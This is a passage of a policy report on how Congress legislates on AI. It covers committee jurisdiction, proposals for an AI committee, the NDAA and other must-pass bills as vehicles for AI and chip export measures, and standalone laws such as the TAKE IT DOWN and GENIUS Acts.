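Congress has tried several times to consider AI as a whole. The results depended heavily on the difference between legislative jurisdiction, which lets a committee send bills to the full chamber, and oversight jurisdiction, which lets it hold hearings and investigate. A House committee generally can't report a bill on a subject that the House hasn't referred to it, according to the House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

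In 2023, Schumer, then majority leader, organized nine closed-door AI forums with Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrat Martin Heinrich, and invited the whole Senate. The guests at the first, in September, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Schumer said afterward that "every single person raised their hand" when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI (Fortune, 2024). That question was too general to reveal any disagreement. The existing committees didn't wait for the forums, and the Senate held two simultaneous public hearings on AI rules the day before the first one (Duball and LaCasse, *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*).

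The Senate AI Working Group, made up of four senators, published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. It wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense, but only the appropriations committees could write bills to provide the money. For most other subjects, the group asked committees to prepare legislation in their own areas, according to Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024).

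The disagreements then emerged in committee. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that Cruz filed dozens of amendments before a Senate Commerce markup that July. The committee approved its bill on the testing institute anyway, but the bill expired in January 2025 without becoming law. By then Republicans had won the Senate, so Schumer no longer controlled the schedule. Senators probably learned a lot about AI from the forums, but the forums gave no one the power to settle disputes between or within committees.

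The House created a bipartisan task force on AI in 2024, with twelve members from each party. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations and favored addressing AI step by step, through existing agencies and committees. The task force couldn't report bills and ended with that Congress. Its chair, Republican Jay Obernolte, now leads the Science subcommittee that covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so a committee that writes bills has some of the task force's expertise.

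House Democrats later set up their own commission, with Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the top Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, as ex officio co-chairs (Representative Lofgren's office, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*). This looks like an improvement on the Senate forums, because the members who would have to act on the commission's advice are helping to write it.

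### Atomic energy and homeland security

*House Committees* (Koempel 2005) explains that the House has sometimes concentrated a subject in one committee, whether new, existing or temporary, and sometimes left it spread among several. Atomic energy is the clearest example of concentration in both chambers. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, with nine members from each chamber. Unlike other joint committees, it could report bills, so the same group could send identical text to the House and the Senate. The law also required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the nuclear program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

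The committee wrote lasting laws, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still the basic law on civilian nuclear power, and the 1957 law that limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. But it also came to promote the industry it oversaw, and members outside the committee had few ways to challenge it. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among several committees.

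The atomic energy precedent is hard to repeat with AI. In 1946, the federal government owned nearly all of the nuclear program and kept much of it secret, so existing committees had fairly small claims to jurisdiction to give up. AI is a commercial technology, and most committees already have bills on it.

Congress faced that problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2002 the House created a temporary select committee of nine members, most of them party leaders, to recommend how to set up a Department of Homeland Security. The standing committees sent it their recommendations, and it assembled a bill. The bill became law that November, about five months after the House created the committee.

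The attempt to make a permanent change went much worse. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the new department answered to at least 88 committees and subcommittees, and urged each chamber to create a single main committee for homeland security. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in January 2005, and the Senate gave the subject to its existing Governmental Affairs Committee. Other committees kept much of their authority over immigration, transportation security and the Coast Guard. In January 2007 the new House committee and the Transportation Committee were still dividing Coast Guard bills between them in a published agreement. By the early 2010s, the department answered to more than 100 committees and subcommittees.

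This partly supports King. When Congress changed its rules after the worst terrorist attack in American history, the existing committees still kept most of their jurisdiction. The 2002 committee succeeded partly because the existing committees had to give up much less. It handled only one bill, and their chairs could expect to get their subjects back. Its members also had the authority of party leaders.

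### The 2026 dispute over an AI committee

In September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the leaders of both parties to create a Senate select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. The committee would have bipartisan leadership, subpoena power and the task of producing "actionable legislative recommendations" (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a bipartisan select committee that month, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

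Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea after Democrats won the Senate. In a letter released on November 19, he asked the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to consider a committee that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint House-Senate committee that would examine AI and develop legislation, while existing committees would get a stronger role in oversight (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

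These descriptions don't settle whether the new committee could report bills, and neither does the word "select". The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can report bills, while many select committees can only investigate and advise. Gallego's September letter describes an advisory committee, but in November he spoke of a single committee that could write laws within six months, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). An advisory committee could also draft a law in six months, but it would then have to give the draft to the chairs it was meant to bypass.

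A committee with power only to investigate would add fairly little, because Democrats gain subpoena power in both chambers on January 3 through existing committees. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised, including those into AI companies, Nvidia and data centers. A select committee could concentrate staff and public attention, which several competing investigations might not, but the Senate will hold many hearings without one.

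A new committee that could report bills would take power from the current chairs, and Senate Commerce would have the most to lose. Cantwell released an AI framework in October that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A new committee could set that work aside just as she took over Commerce. Cruz would lose influence too, since the committee's top Republican normally negotiates its bipartisan bills. The chairs and senior members have a reasonable case for keeping the work, because they have experienced staff and half-finished bills, while a new committee would spend its first months hiring and arguing about its jurisdiction.

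Schumer seems to prefer the existing committees. A spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with incoming Democratic chairs and other members on an AI agenda, so that they could "hit the ground running" in January.

Creating a committee would also take votes from both parties. The Senate can set up a select committee by resolution, but opponents can filibuster the resolution, and Democrats will be four votes short of cloture. Adding a permanent AI committee to Rule XXV would be harder, because ending debate on a change to the standing rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting. A joint committee would also need the House's agreement.

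The question was still open in late November. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to act. The leadership race, which may decide the matter, was also unsettled. On November 23, Newsweek cited a count of 16 Democratic senators for Schumer, 6 for Van Hollen, 3 against Schumer but backing no one else, and about 31 whose position was unclear.

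Even a committee with full power to report bills would speed up only the first part of the process. The eleven AI bills that stalled after clearing committee in the summer of 2026 already had chairs willing to act. Van Hollen's proposals go beyond committees for this reason. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reported that he also wants to change Senate procedure so that bills opposed by powerful companies can't wait indefinitely.

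## Must-pass bills and what they can carry

The eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and then stalled could still become law as part of another bill. Their sponsors can try to add the text to what people in Congress call a must-pass bill, meaning one that Congress can't reasonably let fail. A bill that carries someone else's proposal is called a vehicle.

### What makes a bill must-pass

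A bill is must-pass when the consequences of its failure would be so bad that Congress almost always enacts it. Neither chamber's rules define the category, so whether a bill belongs in it is a judgment about what would happen soon after it failed. Those consequences differ a good deal from bill to bill.

| Kind of bill | What happens if Congress doesn't act | How often it comes up | Main drawback as a vehicle |
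|---|---|---|---|
| NDAA | Authority for some military bonuses and new construction lapses | Every year | Committee leaders can remove additions in private |
| Government funding | Agencies without money shut down | At least once a year | Many additions last only as long as the money |
| Renewal of an expiring program | The program loses its legal authority | Every few years | Additions usually have to fit the program |
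| Emergency spending | Help for a war or disaster arrives late | Irregularly | Sponsors can't plan for it |

A must-pass bill will almost certainly pass eventually, but it may pass very late. Congress let government funding lapse for 43 days in the fall of 2025, even though this kind of lapse does the most damage. Many additions to funding bills limit how an agency can spend that year's money, so they end with the fiscal year. But the big packages that Congress often passes in December can also contain permanent law. The AI in Government Act of 2020, for example, became law as part of a 5,593-page package.

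When Congress let part of the Federal Aviation Administration's authority expire for two weeks in the summer of 2011, the agency sent home nearly 4,000 employees and lost about $30 million a day in ticket taxes. Emergency bills are harder to predict than bills that renew expiring programs. One of them, a foreign aid package passed in April 2024, included the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market.

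The NDAA is unusual among must-pass bills because the military could mostly carry on without it. Appropriations bills supply the money, so soldiers would still get their regular pay. Much of the NDAA's must-pass status comes from its record of passing every year, which no committee chair wants to break. Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025) noted that the bill was about to become law for the 65th consecutive year.

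Suppose a senator values the defense bill at 10 and an AI safety rule at −3. The senator would vote against the rule by itself. If the rule is added to the defense bill, the package is worth 7 to the senator, who votes yes because that is better than having no defense bill. A president may decide not to veto the package for the same reason.

A senator who opposes the rule and helps write the final text can also choose the defense bill without the rule, which is worth the full 10 to them. A must-pass bill therefore protects an addition from opponents who can only vote yes or no, but does very little against opponents who can edit the text. The addition's supporters could threaten to vote down the bill if the addition is cut, but most of them would be bluffing. A senator who values the rule at 3 and the defense bill at 10 would rather pass the defense bill alone than pass nothing.

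### How often bills travel inside other bills

Political scientists use the term "hitchhiker" for a bill that becomes law as part of another bill. For a long time they mostly ignored hitchhikers, because the official record lists them as failed bills. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson used software to compare the text of seemingly failed bills from the Congresses of 1993 to 2014 with that of enacted laws. They counted a bill as a success when its substance appeared in a law.

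They found that more Senate bills became law as "hitchhikers", copied into House bills, than became law on their own. Counting hitchhikers also made Congress look less partisan and hierarchical, because minority-party and junior members had more success passing bills than the usual statistics show. A member who can't get floor time for a bill can still persuade someone to copy it into another one.

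This is good evidence that counts of standalone laws miss a lot of lawmaking. It can't be used to estimate a sponsor's chances of success, because the method finds only the text that got in, not the many requests that committee leaders turned down. Matching text also can't show whether a provision would have passed without the larger bill that carried it.

Glen Krutz studied omnibus packages in *Hitching a Ride* (2001), which covers major legislation from 1949 to 1994. He counted a major bill as an omnibus if it was unusually long and covered at least three broad policy areas or ten narrower ones. These bills almost always became law and helped Congress get more done. They also gave more power to party leaders, who have a large say in what goes into them.

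The period Krutz studied ends before the current style of year-end lawmaking, so the details may have changed. The point about leaders has held up well. A sponsor who attaches a bill to a larger package avoids many votes but depends on the few people who assemble the package.

### The NDAA year

The annual defense bill is the most regular vehicle, and its timetable is fairly predictable. Two Congressional Research Service status reports, *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) and *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), cover one complete cycle and most of the next.

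**Committee drafts.** The Armed Services committees write the first versions of the annual defense bill, usually between May and July. In the House, the committee's chair and its top minority member released their draft of the FY2027 bill on May 26, 2026, and the committee approved a revised text on June 4. The Senate committee works mostly in secret. In June, the full committee and six of its seven subcommittees held closed markups. The committee stage is the best time to add a provision, because text in the base bill stays there unless someone removes it. But outsiders find this stage the hardest to influence, since they may not learn what the Senate draft contains until it is finished.

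**Floor amendments.** An amendment gets no House floor vote if the Rules Committee leaves it out of its special rule. In July 2026 the committee allowed 320 amendments, and the House finished them in two days, partly by bundling. The floor list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* shows that one bundle, adopted by a single voice vote, included an amendment inserting the full text of the TRUST Act, a separate bill on military vetting. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reported that the House also added parts of the SHIPS Act, a bill to support American shipbuilding. In the Senate, committee leaders combine the amendments they can agree on into a manager's amendment or manager's package, which can add dozens of provisions at once.

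**The leaders' negotiation.** The House and Senate must then agree on one text. The older method is a conference committee, but Congress didn't set one up for the fiscal 2022, 2023, 2025 or 2026 bills. Instead, the chairs of the two Armed Services committees and their minority counterparts negotiated in private, and their staff did much of the work. These negotiators can keep a provision, rewrite it, drop it or add one that neither chamber has passed.

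**Clearance by other chairs.** When a provision touches another committee's subject, the negotiators by custom ask that committee's leaders to clear it. For a chip export measure, those committees are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. One firm objection often keeps a provision out, though party leaders can overrule a chair if they care enough. Because this stage overlaps with the negotiation, it is often hard for outsiders to tell who blocked a provision.

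In the final votes on the FY2026 defense bill, members who disliked one provision had to accept it or vote against the entire bill. Negotiators released the text, which was almost 3,100 pages long, on the evening of December 7, 2025. The House approved it 312–112 three days later, the Senate passed it unchanged 77–20 on December 17, and Trump signed it the next day. The text was an amendment to an unrelated bill that the Senate had already passed, which saved procedural steps.

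Most of the important additions that fail are dropped during negotiation and clearance. When the Senate passed its version of the NDAA in October 2025, the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* highlighted three of Chair Tim Scott's priorities in the bill, which were a large housing bill, a measure protecting military bases from foreign adversaries, and an extension of the Defense Production Act. Two months later, the housing bill had been removed and the other two remained. Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025) reported that the final text also left out wider fertility coverage for military families, even though both chambers' bills had included it.

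The same thing seemed to be happening to the FY2027 bill. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Israel defense, intelligence proposals likely to be dropped from NDAA*, negotiators were likely to cut provisions on joint US–Israeli defense research and intelligence sharing that lawmakers from both parties had tried to remove.

### A shakier vehicle in 2026

The FY2027 bill has had a much rougher year than its predecessor.

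| Vote | FY2026 bill | FY2027 bill |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services Committee | 55–2 | 44–12 |
| Senate Armed Services Committee | 26–1 | 18–9 |
| House passage | 231–196 | 216–212 |
| Senate | Passed 77–20 in October | Failed cloture 50–46 in July |

House leaders lost the vote on the special rule for debating the bill, 198–224, on June 30. Three weeks later they won, 214–211, on a second rule that also attached a voter eligibility bill to the text the House would send to the Senate. A provision like that puts the bill's other additions at risk because it gives senators a reason to oppose the whole bill.

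In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate from taking up its own version of the defense policy bill, so it didn't debate amendments that month (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate hadn't passed a version by then.

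The bill may still pass. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has finished the defense bill an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, and it finished the FY2026 bill 78 days in. But when the Senate skips its own debate, senators who would normally offer amendments on the floor have to ask the negotiators to add them instead, so even more of the bill depends on a few people negotiating in private.

### The AI provisions that got through

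The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act began as a bill from leaders of the House Science Committee. The House added it to its version of the FY2021 defense bill in July 2020, and it remained in the defense bill through the final negotiation and the veto override. The act created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, authorized money for research institutes, and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The agency published that framework in January 2023, and many companies now use it as a reference.

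Very little of this concerns the military. Congress could attach a research bill to a defense bill because both parties liked it, the committees with jurisdiction supported it, and companies had no reason to oppose it. The research bill might well have passed on its own if Congress had found the time.

The FY2026 act has more AI provisions, and they deal with more serious risks. Three of them show how far they reach.

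- **Section 1533** told the Pentagon to create a team by June 1, 2026, to develop a common way of assessing the AI models it uses.
- **Section 1535** told it to set up a steering committee by April 1, 2026, to plan for much more advanced AI, including systems that could match or exceed people at most tasks. The committee's report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.
- **Section 1061** requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its own policy on autonomous weapons, which normally calls for senior officials to review such weapons before the military develops or fields them.

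All three sections bind the Pentagon and put no general duty on frontier developers. A company that sells models to the military may have to answer the assessment team's questions, but a developer could ignore all three sections if it turned down military work.

Public information doesn't make clear whether the Pentagon met the April and June deadlines, and Congress set no penalty for missing them. Compliance will be easier to check for the steering committee's report, because members of the defense committees will know in February whether they have received it. If the Pentagon ignores these sections, the committees can withhold money or call officials to testify, but they have to care enough to do so.

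### Two years of failed additions

Supporters of AI legislation hoped to pass a package of bills in the last weeks of 2024. The most important part for AI safety would have authorized the government's AI testing institute, and committees in both chambers had approved it. In October, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to pass it by the end of the year. Congress passed a defense bill and a funding bill in December, but neither included it.

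The November election probably hurt the package. Republicans had won the Senate, and Ted Cruz, who had fought the institute bill in committee, was about to become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. He had little reason to make a deal in December because he would have more power the next month.

A must-pass bill can also lose the measures attached to it after negotiators have finished, as happened with the year-end funding bill. Leaders of both parties had agreed on more than 1,500 pages, which included the TAKE IT DOWN Act and limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Elon Musk and then Trump, who was still president-elect, attacked the bill on December 18. Within three days, Congress had passed a much shorter bill without either measure.

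Both measures became law in 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed on its own, and the investment limits returned in the FY2026 defense bill. The Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025) listed a version of those limits, the FIGHT China Act, among the committee's three main wins. A sponsor whose measure is dropped from one must-pass bill can wait for the next, if the objectors have changed their minds or lost their influence.

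The GAIN AI Act failed in a more ordinary way. It would have required companies such as Nvidia to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In October 2025 it entered the Senate's defense bill in a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) called noncontroversial. The term fit the Senate's procedure better than the proposal itself. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) reported that the chip industry had been trying to block the measure and called the vote a setback for the industry.

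Senators approved the package by unanimous consent and then passed the full defense bill 77–20, so no senator had to take a separate position on chip exports. Because the bill also set policy for the whole military, negotiators could ignore that vote much more easily than a recorded 77–20 vote on the chip measure alone.

By November 20, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Two weeks later it was out of the defense bill, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported. The White House only had to persuade the people editing the text and didn't need to threaten to veto the defense bill, a threat that would have been hard to believe.

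| Proposal | Vehicle | Earlier progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act | FY2021 NDAA | In the House's defense bill | Enacted |
| AI testing institute | Year-end bills of 2024 | Committee approval in both chambers | Left out |
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI | 2024 funding bill, then FY2026 NDAA | In the leaders' 2024 agreement | Dropped, then enacted |
| Pentagon AI assessment team | FY2026 NDAA | Armed Services committees' own subject | Enacted |
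| GAIN AI Act | FY2026 NDAA | In the Senate's defense bill | Dropped |

This sample isn't random and is far too small to give a success rate. Still, in these cases, a proposal's earlier progress was a poor guide to whether it passed. Having no powerful opponent left by December helped more.

### The chip bills of 2026

Supporters of chip controls tried again almost immediately. The Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and on December 19, 2025, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared the bill's review process to the one for arms sales.

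Mast's committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, with support from both parties. That version would have banned sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The committee later approved two related bills. In April, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version of AI OVERWATCH with two more cosponsors from each party, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

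| Bill | What it would do | Who would feel it most |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries for a time, and let Congress review other advanced chip sales | Nvidia and other American chip designers |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track AI chips abroad, to catch smuggling | Chip exporters and their foreign customers |
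| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan |

On July 14, 2026, news broke that all three were in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill. A news item reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators and noted that the administration hadn't publicly taken a position. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) announced the same day that Banks had "secured" the act's inclusion. That was premature, because the Senate also voted that day against taking up the defense bill, so the manager's amendment could not be offered on the floor.

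China's government objected within days (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026), and the American chip industry was also opposed. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the administration's view clearer when he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). A year earlier, White House opposition at about this stage had been enough to get the GAIN AI Act dropped.

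This time the negotiation favored the bills. On December 3, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott supported them for the first time. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this a "significant endorsement" of measures that committee members wanted in the year-end package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and that Scott's approval was the last one they needed.

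That account is secondhand, but it matches how clearance normally works. The bills had bipartisan sponsors, a House committee's approval and a place in the manager's amendment by mid-July, but still had to wait almost five months for one chair's clearance.

Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China. Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million a year earlier lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, and pressed Huang on why he now seemed to take a different view. In an interview that evening, Banks accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings (PBS News, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026).

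The political calendar may have mattered as much as the hearing. In December 2024, opponents of the AI institute had reason to delay because they could expect a friendlier Senate in January. Opponents of the chip bills have less reason to delay now, because Democrats are about to take over both chambers, their leaders also want tighter controls, and the next Congress might write something stricter.

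The bills had also become softer along the way. The July manager's amendment had cut the minimum ban on Blackwell-class sales from two years to 18 months. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators changed it to require US permission first. Allied countries would get 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Another provision in the package would limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centers abroad, which an export ban alone wouldn't stop.

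The ban would mostly turn existing policy into law, since the administration already doesn't allow Blackwell sales to China. But the administration can now change that policy by itself, while under the bill it would need Congress's agreement until the 18 months were up.

Congress's new power to review other chip sales is probably weaker than it looks. Congress would have 30 days to block a license. If it had to pass a joint resolution to do so, as it does for arms sales, the president could veto the resolution, and opponents of the sale would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution.

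*Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, December 7, 2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to pass the export controls in the defense bill without delay. At that point, the three bills had got past the stage at which the GAIN AI Act died, but they still needed the final votes and the president's signature. If the defense bill somehow failed to become law before January 3, all three would expire with it.

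### Is this a bad way to write technology law?

Critics complain that nobody reads these bills. That is nearly true of the FY2026 act, since House members had three days to read almost 3,100 pages. Supporters of adding other measures to these bills reply that most of the additions have already had hearings or committee votes as separate bills.

The fiscal 2019 defense bill gives that reply some support. It contained the Export Control Reform Act, which is still the main legal basis for controls on AI chips, and a law expanding the government's review of foreign investments. The House had passed a version of the investment law 400–2 before the final negotiation. Both were major laws, and it would be hard to argue that they passed unnoticed.

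The reply is weaker when applied to the final wording. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH with a two-year ban. The Senate manager's amendment that July contained an 18-month version. The Senate then voted against taking up the defense bill, so senators could not debate the shorter ban or offer an amendment to lengthen it. The shorter ban may be the better policy, but the committee's vote shows only that it supported a stricter bill.

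Private drafting can also leave vague text that nobody has a chance to fix. Section 889 of the same fiscal 2019 act barred federal agencies from contracting with any company that "uses" certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms. Contractors couldn't tell how far the ban extended to their offices and suppliers, especially abroad. The agencies published a rule explaining the ban only a month before it took effect in August 2020. By then, the Pentagon's head of purchasing had already warned Congress that contractors might not be ready. A public markup would have given contractors an obvious time to complain, though it might not have caught the problem, since committees approve plenty of vague text.

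The most serious objection to relying on the defense bill for AI safety law is that it favors some subjects over others. AI provisions for the Pentagon get in easily because the Armed Services committees oversee the Pentagon and also write the bill. Measures against China are easy to justify on national security grounds. A rule to protect American teenagers from chatbots has to compete with both for space, though senators have tried to add child safety measures to the FY2027 bill. If Congress legislates on AI mainly through the NDAA, it will probably produce detailed rules for military AI and exports and very few for AI that companies sell in the United States.

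This bias comes more from politics than from any legal limit. The FY2021 defense bill also contained the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of ordinary businesses to report their owners to the Treasury. Congress can therefore use a defense bill to regulate private companies that have nothing to do with the military. A requirement that frontier developers test their models for help with biological weapons would fit in a defense bill more naturally than the ownership reporting requirement did.

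Negotiators would still have to clear such a requirement with committee leaders. If the Federal Trade Commission enforced it, they would go to the leaders of Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce, the same committees that would handle the proposal as a standalone bill. Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill can spare its sponsor the search for floor time and the 60 votes for cloture on a separate bill, but it usually can't get the proposal past a committee chair who opposes it. State governments and their allies can lobby the same chairs, and the attempt to put a ban on state AI laws into the FY2026 defense bill failed even with the president's support.

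## Standalone bills: technology laws that passed on their own

Congress sometimes passes a technology law as a standalone bill. It passed two in 2025: the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent, and the GENIUS Act, on a type of digital currency. Most federal AI legislation so far has passed inside must-pass bills, but the common claim that technology law passes only that way is not literally true.

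### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, each learned that classmates had used AI software to make fake nude images of them. Berry's mother contacted Senator Ted Cruz's office, which drafted a bill (Chow, 2025, *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse*). The bill made it a crime to publish nude images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-generated. It also required social media and similar sites to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice (Senate Commerce Committee, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*).

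Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, and the Senate passed it twice, The 19th (2025) reported. After the first vote, House Republican leaders never brought it to the floor, according to Deseret News (2025), and the funding bill that was supposed to include it failed that December.

The second attempt took about three months. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy shows that the Senate took the bill out of the Commerce Committee by unanimous consent on February 13, 2025, and passed it the same day. Cruz chaired that committee, so he gave up nothing by skipping its markup. The House passed the bill 409–2 under suspension of the rules on April 28, and Trump signed it on May 19.

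The main change between the two attempts was who supported the bill and how much power they had. Cruz had become a committee chair, and First Lady Melania Trump held a roundtable for the bill at the Capitol on March 3. A spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that floor time is the hardest thing to get for bills like this and that the House moved quickly because of the First Lady. Cruz's office had good reason to flatter her, but the timing fits that account, since the House passed the bill eight weeks after the roundtable.

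Cruz's staff also worked to keep technology companies from opposing the bill, and Meta and Snapchat endorsed it. An advocate at Encode, a group that supported the bill, told Chow that companies were comfortable with it because it did not change Section 230. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty through its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. Almost forty states already had laws against online abuse of this kind, according to Orrick's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law, Introducing Landmark Federal Protections* (2025), so the basic idea was familiar.

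Twelve organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned the Senate that the bill could suppress lawful speech, because someone could falsely report an image as intimate and a platform with 48 hours to act might delete it without checking. Other critics feared that Trump would use the Federal Trade Commission against his opponents. Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) reported that encryption advocates objected too. Any senator could have blocked the unanimous consent request, but none did. Only two House members voted no, both Republicans.

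The act, often described as the first major federal law on harm from AI, applies to the people who publish the images and the sites that host them. It puts no duty on the companies that build image generators. That made it much easier to pass than a law telling developers how to test their models.

### A similar bill that stalled

The DEFIANCE Act deals with nearly the same harm. It would let people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes sue those who knowingly make or share them for damages of $150,000 or more, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026. The House had still not voted on it by November 17, when Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

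The DEFIANCE Act has stalled in Congress, although it has sympathetic victims, bipartisan sponsors and a famous campaigner. It also has the endorsement of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a free speech group. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page by Fight for the Future, links to that endorsement. Congress did enact the bill that the Center had warned against.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the House version, says the bill is stuck because her name is on it, according to *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026). She may be right, since a Republican Speaker has little reason to give her a victory. But House leaders may also feel that they dealt with deepfakes in 2025, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

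### The GENIUS Act

The GENIUS Act regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, and report those reserves publicly each month. The act had no victim campaigning publicly for it, as Elliston Berry did for the Take It Down Act.

Much of the industry wanted these rules, because federal approval would make banks and payment companies more willing to use stablecoins. Lawmakers also had reason to listen to crypto companies, whose main political action committee and its affiliates had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections.

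Even so, the bill nearly failed. The first cloture vote, on May 8, 2025, went 48–49 after several Democrats who had supported the bill in committee asked for changes. Many Democrats also objected that the bill did nothing to stop the president's family from profiting from its own stablecoin business. Majority Leader John Thune allowed more time for negotiation, and eleven days later the Senate voted 66–32 to move ahead. It passed the bill 68–30 on June 17, with 18 Democrats in favor.

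In 2022, Schumer wanted 60 senators to promise their votes before he would schedule the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. Thune instead lost a vote in public and then used more floor time to win the next one. A leader will do that when the president and a rich industry both want the bill.

In the House, conservatives blocked the GENIUS Act for a day because they also wanted a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. Trump met with them, and to get the standalone bill through, leaders had to promise to put the ban in the annual defense bill, which is must-pass legislation. The House passed the GENIUS Act 308–122 on July 17, and Trump signed it the next day. The final defense bill left out the ban.

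### Standalone AI laws in 2026

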